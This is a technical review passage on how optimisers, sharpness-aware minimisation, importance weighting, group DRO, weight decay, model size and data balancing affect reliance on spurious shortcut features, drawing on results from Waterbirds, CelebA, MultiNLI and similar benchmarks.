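Sign descent weakens the shortcut if B(1−2ρ) is above 1 and strengthens it otherwise. A faint pixel corresponds to a small B. A coloured patch, or a handwritten digit above a photograph of a truck, is easier to learn than the core feature and behaves more like a shortcut with a large B. Learning features at similar rates helps whichever feature would otherwise have been learned more slowly, so its effect on robustness depends on whether that is the core feature or the shortcut.

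The linear theory explains less about trained networks than about networks partway through training. With squared error, GD and spectral GD both eventually learn every direction at full strength and differ only in the order they learn them, so the theory doesn't explain why the pixel still dominated Muon's network at the end of training.

Learning everything at once may also prevent a network from finding structure that different parts of a task share. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network that connected seven inputs to seven outputs through one shared layer. Each input had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. After SGD, the network also gave the right answers on the other 35 pairings, while after spectral GD it had memorised its training pairings. A shared solution has a larger gradient because it serves many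 pairings at once, so GD learns it first, whereas spectral GD discards that difference in gradient size.

They saw a similar contrast in a small transformer that learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. When trained with SGD, it could count in steps of a size it had never seen, but not when trained with Muon. However, the SGD-trained model lost this ability when they switched to cross-entropy loss, or added layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models. The result is therefore weak evidence about how Muon behaves at the scale where developers use it.

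### Sharpness-aware minimisation

From the current weights w, with batch loss C and gradient g, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) takes a step uphill of fixed length r. It computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights:

w̃ = w + r·g/‖g‖, then w ← w − η·∇C(w̃).

Each SAM update needs two gradient computations. For small r, the gradient at w̃ is approximately the gradient of C + r·‖∇C‖. SAM therefore explicitly penalises large gradients of the batch loss, much as SGD does implicitly through its finite steps.

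Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, study how the uphill step affects features, without considering flatness. Suppose a network's last layer gives weight 2 to an easy feature and 1 to a hard one. In one example, the easy feature has value 1 and the hard one 0.2, both in favour of the correct label. The margin is 2.2, and the example's weight in the gradient is 0.10. If the uphill step changes only the last layer and has length r = 1, it lowers the two last-layer weights to about 1.02 and 0.80. The margin falls to 1.18, and the example's weight in the gradient rises to 0.24.

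The gradient that trains each feature is proportional to the training example's weight times the feature's last-layer weight. In this case, it grows by 20% for the easy feature and 89% for the hard one, because examples that the easy feature already fits count for more than they would under SGD, and the easy feature loses more of its last-layer weight than the hard one.

Springer and colleagues tested this on data with a straight-line feature and a spiral feature, each of which predicts the label perfectly. SGD learned the spiral badly, but perturbing only the last layer, as in the example, was enough for the network to learn it well, and a larger r helped more. When they imposed the two effects separately, each improved learning of the spiral by a similar amount, and imposing both matched the result of the perturbed training. This is good causal evidence, though only for a network built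 to keep the two features apart. On CelebA and Waterbirds, they confirmed that SAM weights the examples more evenly but couldn't isolate the second effect.

They measured features in ordinary networks by fitting a linear classifier for each feature on balanced data. The table gives each classifier's error in per cent. FMNIST-MNIST pairs pictures of clothing with handwritten digits, and the "easier" feature is the one with the lower error under SGD.

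| Data set | Easier feature | SGD | SAM | Harder feature | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird | 11.7 | 7.8 | background | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CelebA | hair colour | 10.9 | 8.7 | gender | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | 0.1 | 0.1 | photograph | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | digit | 5.8 | 0.3 | clothing | 11.6 | 10.5 |

With learning rates tuned for both methods, SAM matched or improved on SGD for every feature. On Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST, however, the easier feature gained most, whereas the balancing account predicts that the harder one should. The gain on those two data sets looks more like a general improvement in features than a balancing of them.

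Vasudeva and colleagues describe the shortcut as simpler than the core feature in all four standard benchmarks, but in the table the bird was easier to read from the network than the background, and hair colour was easier to read than gender. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to predict the core feature, which may explain the order. If the core feature is already easier to read, making the two features equally easy to read would mostly benefit the shortcut.

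These errors measure what a refitted last layer could achieve, so they don't show whether the original network would be more accurate on its worst group. Barsbey and colleagues measured predictions directly in their tests of ASAM and found mixed results.

### Do flat minima predict robustness?

Researchers proposed SAM because they expected flat minima, those with low sharpness, to generalise better. Springer and colleagues cite several studies that question this even for ordinary test data, because some sharp minima generalise well and some flat ones poorly. The link looks weaker still under distribution shift. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Andriushchenko, Croce and others, in which flatness could correlate with better accuracy on data like the training set but often failed to predict accuracy on shifted data, and sometimes correlated with lower accuracy on that data.

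They also cite Zhou and others, who found that SGD reaches flatter minima than Adam. If that holds for the benchmark networks above, Adam reached sharper minima but had higher worst-group accuracy. Nobody measured sharpness in those runs, so this is only suggestive.

Flatness alone may not be enough to identify a robust network. Cross-entropy has little curvature at large margins, so a network that uses the background and has memorised the 56 waterbirds on land can lie in as flat a region of the loss as a network that recognises the birds.

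## Reweighting, weight decay, stopping time and model size

Giving minority examples more weight in the loss is a more direct way to affect minority groups than changing the optimiser. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land could count about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so that the two groups contribute equally. This is importance weighting, a standard statistical method for training data that differ from the test data. However, the weights may make little difference in a large network trained until it fits every training example.

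### How the weights lose their effect

Under the exponential loss, an example with weight v and margin m has a loss of

v·exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln v)).

A weight of 62 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by ln 62, or about 4.1. This shift is large early in training, but on separable data the margins grow without limit, so a fixed shift matters less and less. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) note in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to duplicating it, which leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged.

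The fading can be very slow. In the earlier data set with majority examples at (1, 1) and minority examples at (3, −1), the maximum-margin classifier relies equally on the core and spurious features. The table shows the spurious weight as a percentage of the core weight during training with the exponential loss, starting from zero weights, for ρ = 0.05.

| Training time | No weighting | Majority and minority weighted equally |
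|---|---|---|
| Start | 82% | 0% |
| 300 | 88% | 58% |
| 9 million | 91% | 77% |
| Limit | 100% | 100% |

Reweighting has a large effect early in training, and part of that effect lasts for any practical training time. It can also work permanently if the solution that training converges to doesn't use the shortcut. In the four-point model, equal weighting keeps the spurious weight at zero throughout training.

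Byrd and Lipton (2018) found in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that the effect of importance weights fades as real networks train. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly influenced the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of test images that the network classified as dogs was no longer clearly related to the weights. When they fine-tuned BERT on a paraphrase task, the predictions of the more extremely weighted models took more than 100 epochs to settle, although people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

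An L2 penalty restored some of the effect of importance weighting, presumably by stopping the network's weights from growing until only the support vectors mattered. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training but doesn't penalise large network weights, restored none of it. A ResNet with batch normalisation also stayed sensitive to the importance weights, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. They weighted classes rather than groups, so their experiments show how the effect of weighting fades but not what happens to a network's reliance on a shortcut.

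Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the fading. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the theory to methods that keep changing the weights. Their "generalised reweighting" covers any method that reduces

Σ qᵢ(t)·ℓᵢ(w)

at step t, where the example weights qᵢ(t) add up to 1.

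When a linear model with more parameters than examples is trained on squared error, every update is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the example weights. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination, added to the starting point, fits all the data. Any reweighting method that reaches a perfect fit therefore ends at the same solution as plain training. Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks, provided that the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. For a linear model trained on the logistic loss, reweighted and plain training both converge to the maximum-margin direction.

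An L2 penalty helps only if it keeps the model from fitting the data closely. If a wide network is trained with squared error and its training loss stays below ε, its outputs differ from those of plain training without the penalty by an amount of order √ε. Zhai and colleagues illustrated this with a linear model and six handwritten digits. Plain training, importance weighting and group DRO all reached the same weights with a penalty of 0.1, but with a penalty of 10 they reached different weights and no longer fitted the data.

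These theorems assume unlimited training and networks so wide that they behave like linear models. Neither assumption holds for a ResNet trained for 300 epochs, so reweighting could still help there.

### Losses with heavier tails

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the loss is at fault, not the size of the model. Their loss has the usual shape at small margins, but for margins above a threshold β it is

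1/(m − β + 1)^α.

Doubling every margin then divides all the losses by nearly the same factor once the margins are large, so no example drops out of the sum faster than the others. For a linear model, gradient descent converges to the direction that minimises

Σ vᵢ/mᵢ^α

among weight vectors of length 1 that classify every example correctly. This limit depends on the weights vᵢ.

In the example above with α = 1, the spurious weight in the limit is 86% of the core weight without reweighting and 39% if the majority and minority have equal total weight. It reaches zero if the minority has nine times the total weight of the majority, so giving the minority more than equal weight can help. Wang and colleagues prove something similar for imbalanced classes. If one class has τ times as many examples as the other, the usual weight for the smaller class is τ, but their theorem uses about τ³, which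 balances the gradients of the two classes. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier can have a test error of at least 1/8 while the reweighted classifier's error goes to zero.

They tested the loss on a 2% sample of CelebA with 33 images in the smallest group, training a ResNet-50 without regularisation beyond the point where it fit the training data perfectly. On a group-balanced test set, weighting raised accuracy with the polynomial loss and had little effect with cross-entropy. Squaring the weights raised accuracy further. Combined with group DRO, the polynomial loss achieved a worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than a rival loss that rescales and shifts the network's outputs did. But ordinary cross-entropy on a balanced subset of the data was a strong baseline, so a new loss may not be necessary.

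### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group DRO sets the weights during training. Its objective is the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over w: max over groups g of (1/n_g)·Σ ℓᵢ(w), with the sum over the n_g examples in group g.

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it draws examples from one group, multiplies that group's weight by exp(step size × loss on those examples), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then takes an SGD step scaled by q_g. Groups with high losses gain weight, but if the network fits every training example, all the groups have training losses near zero and reweighting has little left to correct.

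The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent. Strong weight decay here means λ = 1 on Waterbirds and λ = 0.1 on CelebA, compared with the usual 0.0001.

| Data set | Method | Standard settings | Strong weight decay | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | plain training | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | plain training | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
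| CelebA | group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | plain training | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI | group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

At standard settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI, as the theory predicts. But on Waterbirds it did 17 points better, far more than sampling error would explain, even though the networks trained with and without it both fitted every training image. The group weights probably changed the path of training, and 300 epochs were too few for the effect to fade.

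Regularisation made group DRO much better and plain training much worse on the two image datasets. With strong weight decay, a network cannot fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst training group was 35.7% with plain training and 97.5% with group DRO. Early stopping had a similar effect. For BERT on MultiNLI, stronger weight decay did not help, but early stopping did.

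Group DRO with strong weight decay still overfit somewhat on Waterbirds. Accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant, so that small groups had to reach a lower loss. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

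### Weight decay can favour a shortcut

The poor results of plain training with strong weight decay have a counterpart in linear regression. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) add a penalty of λ‖w‖². To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the core part of an input with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, this covariance is zero on average. As λ increases, the covariance rises at first and eventually falls back to zero.

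A case with two features shows why. Suppose the target equals the core feature, both features have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, as with ρ = 0.05. With unlimited data, the weights are

w_core = (λ + 0.19)/((1+λ)² − 0.81) and w_spur = 0.9λ/((1+λ)² − 0.81).

| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Spurious/core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 76% |
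| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 88% |

Sharing the prediction between two correlated features allows a shorter weight vector, so the penalty moves weight to the shortcut. At large λ the spurious weight falls only because every weight does, and the ratio of spurious to core weight keeps rising. The eventual fall in Bombari and Mondelli's measure therefore doesn't mean that the model has stopped using the shortcut. For a classifier, the ratio is the more useful guide, because only the direction of the weights affects predictions.

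They also prove, under conditions that include having many more examples than inputs, that the λ with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where the covariance is still rising. Choosing weight decay by average performance would then select a model that relies on the shortcut to some extent. Their upper bound on the covariance is larger when the shortcut is simple, meaning that it varies strongly along a few directions, as a mostly uniform background does. When they made the backgrounds of boat and truck images less simple in this sense, the model relied on them less.

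Milder weight decay may still help deep networks. In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, an L2 penalty improved unbiased accuracy on coloured digits about as much as a larger learning rate did. Sagawa and colleagues used penalties strong enough to stop the network fitting its minority examples, which may explain the difference.

### Larger models and memorisation

A larger model can memorise more exceptions, which should make it more likely to rely on a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, using an objective that weighted all groups equally. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet10. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while networks wide enough to fit the training set had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds they fitted a logistic regression to random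 combinations of features from a pretrained network. The worst-group test error was 26.6% with 90 combinations, and at least 42.4% once there were enough to fit every training image.

They explain this by comparing how much each solution must memorise. The earlier memorisation argument assumed a perfect core feature, but here the core feature is noisy, so a model that uses only this feature must memorise a fraction of all n training examples. A model that relies on a cleaner shortcut must memorise only the minority examples. The squared length of its weight vector grows with the number of minority examples, while that of the core-only model grows with n. If the minority is small enough, the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut.

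They prove that the worst-group error of a sufficiently large linear model is then at least 2/3, even with reweighting. However, the theorem requires at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, while Waterbirds has 19. Their simulations show the same pattern at a more ordinary ratio of nine to one. The harm disappeared when they balanced the groups or made the shortcut uninformative.

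Pham and colleagues found no such harm under plain training. They varied the depth and width of ResNets, VGG networks and BERT, with and without pretraining, and larger models did no worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained ResNet152 was about 18% lower than that of a ResNet18. Size made little difference on CelebA or for networks trained from scratch.

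The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different training objectives. In the 2020 experiments, plain training had poor worst-group accuracy at every size. Reweighting changes which examples a small model gets right, because the model can't fit them all, but it loses much of its effect on a large model that can. Extra size therefore does harm mostly by removing the benefit of reweighting, which plain training never had. Pretraining gives larger models a separate advantage, possibly because they start with better features.

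Bombari and Mondelli offer a related explanation for why size might stop mattering. They study a model with p fixed random features and a trained output layer, where p is much larger than the number of examples n. Its predictions approach those of a linear regression on the 2d original inputs with a penalty of

λ̃ = (2d/n)·κ + (2d/(c·p))·λ,

where c and κ are constants that depend on the activation function. Even with no explicit penalty, the model behaves as if it had one, and so it can learn the shortcut. But the first term doesn't depend on p, so once the model is very large, making it larger hardly changes its reliance on the shortcut. This fits the flat results for networks trained from scratch, though those networks also learn their features, which this model leaves out.

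### Removing data instead of reweighting it

Removing examples can change the maximum-margin classifier, even though duplicating them can't. In 2020 experiments, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained with reweighting on all the data. The average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. With most of the majority-group examples removed, using the core feature requires much less memorisation, and larger models did better on the worst group instead of worse.

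Balancing groups requires group labels, but balancing classes doesn't. LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways to balance classes when fine-tuning pretrained networks:

- Subsetting discards examples from the larger class.
- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often.
- Upweighting increases their loss.

On CelebA and CivilComments, upsampling and upweighting raised worst-group accuracy at first, but as training continued, that accuracy collapsed until it was no better than without balancing.

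On CelebA, subsetting avoided the collapse. Both subsetting and upsampling raise the share of blond men in a typical batch from 0.9% to 2.9%, so this share can't explain the difference. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that upsampling repeats the same few images so often that the network overfits them. On Waterbirds, subsetting did harm because it discards landbirds and would leave only about 56 of the 184 on water. Discarding part of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one did better than either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

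Idrissi and others (2022) viewed upsampling more favourably. According to LaBonte and colleagues, Idrissi and others saw a collapse only for a linear classifier on artificial data, and got good results on the real benchmarks after searching over many training settings. They used group labels to choose the settings. LaBonte and colleagues used standard settings without early stopping and trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual. Together, the results suggest that upsampling works if training stops at the right time, which is hard to do without group labels.

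Group balance also seems to explain why retraining the last layer on held-out data can improve worst-group accuracy even when those data are not fully balanced. The experiments in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* did not support an earlier explanation based on maximum margins, and instead pointed to better group balance in the held-out data.

### What tuning can replace

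Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the fairest comparison between plain training and methods that use group labels, because they searched the same range of weight-decay strengths for each method and stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Equal sampling means drawing from every group equally often. The figures are worst-group test accuracies in per cent.

| Data set | Plain training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
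|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO had a small extra advantage because its search also included the adjustment for group size. Tuning weight decay and stopping time still left plain training 11 to 41 points behind group DRO. Equal sampling came close to group DRO on the image datasets but did worse than plain training on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasised the rarest group.

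This search did not cover batch size or learning rate. Puli and colleagues varied both learning rate and weight decay on CelebA. On CelebA and Waterbirds, plain training came within three points of Just Train Twice but stayed about ten points behind the best margin-control loss. So plain training with a well-tuned optimiser can come close to a method that infers which examples are in the minority, although on CivilComments it was almost ten points behind Just Train Twice.

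None of these studies compares small batches and large learning rates with group DRO in the same set-up, so the batch-size gain of about 11 points on Waterbirds can't be compared directly with the 28-point gain from group DRO. Tuning also needs group labels, since all these comparisons used them on the validation data to choose the settings, but it can avoid the need for group labels on the much larger training set.

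Refitting the last layer on group-balanced data can also be combined with a better optimiser. In the MNIST-CIFAR experiments by Vasudeva and colleagues, the networks that did best on the worst group used both, with Adam as the optimiser.
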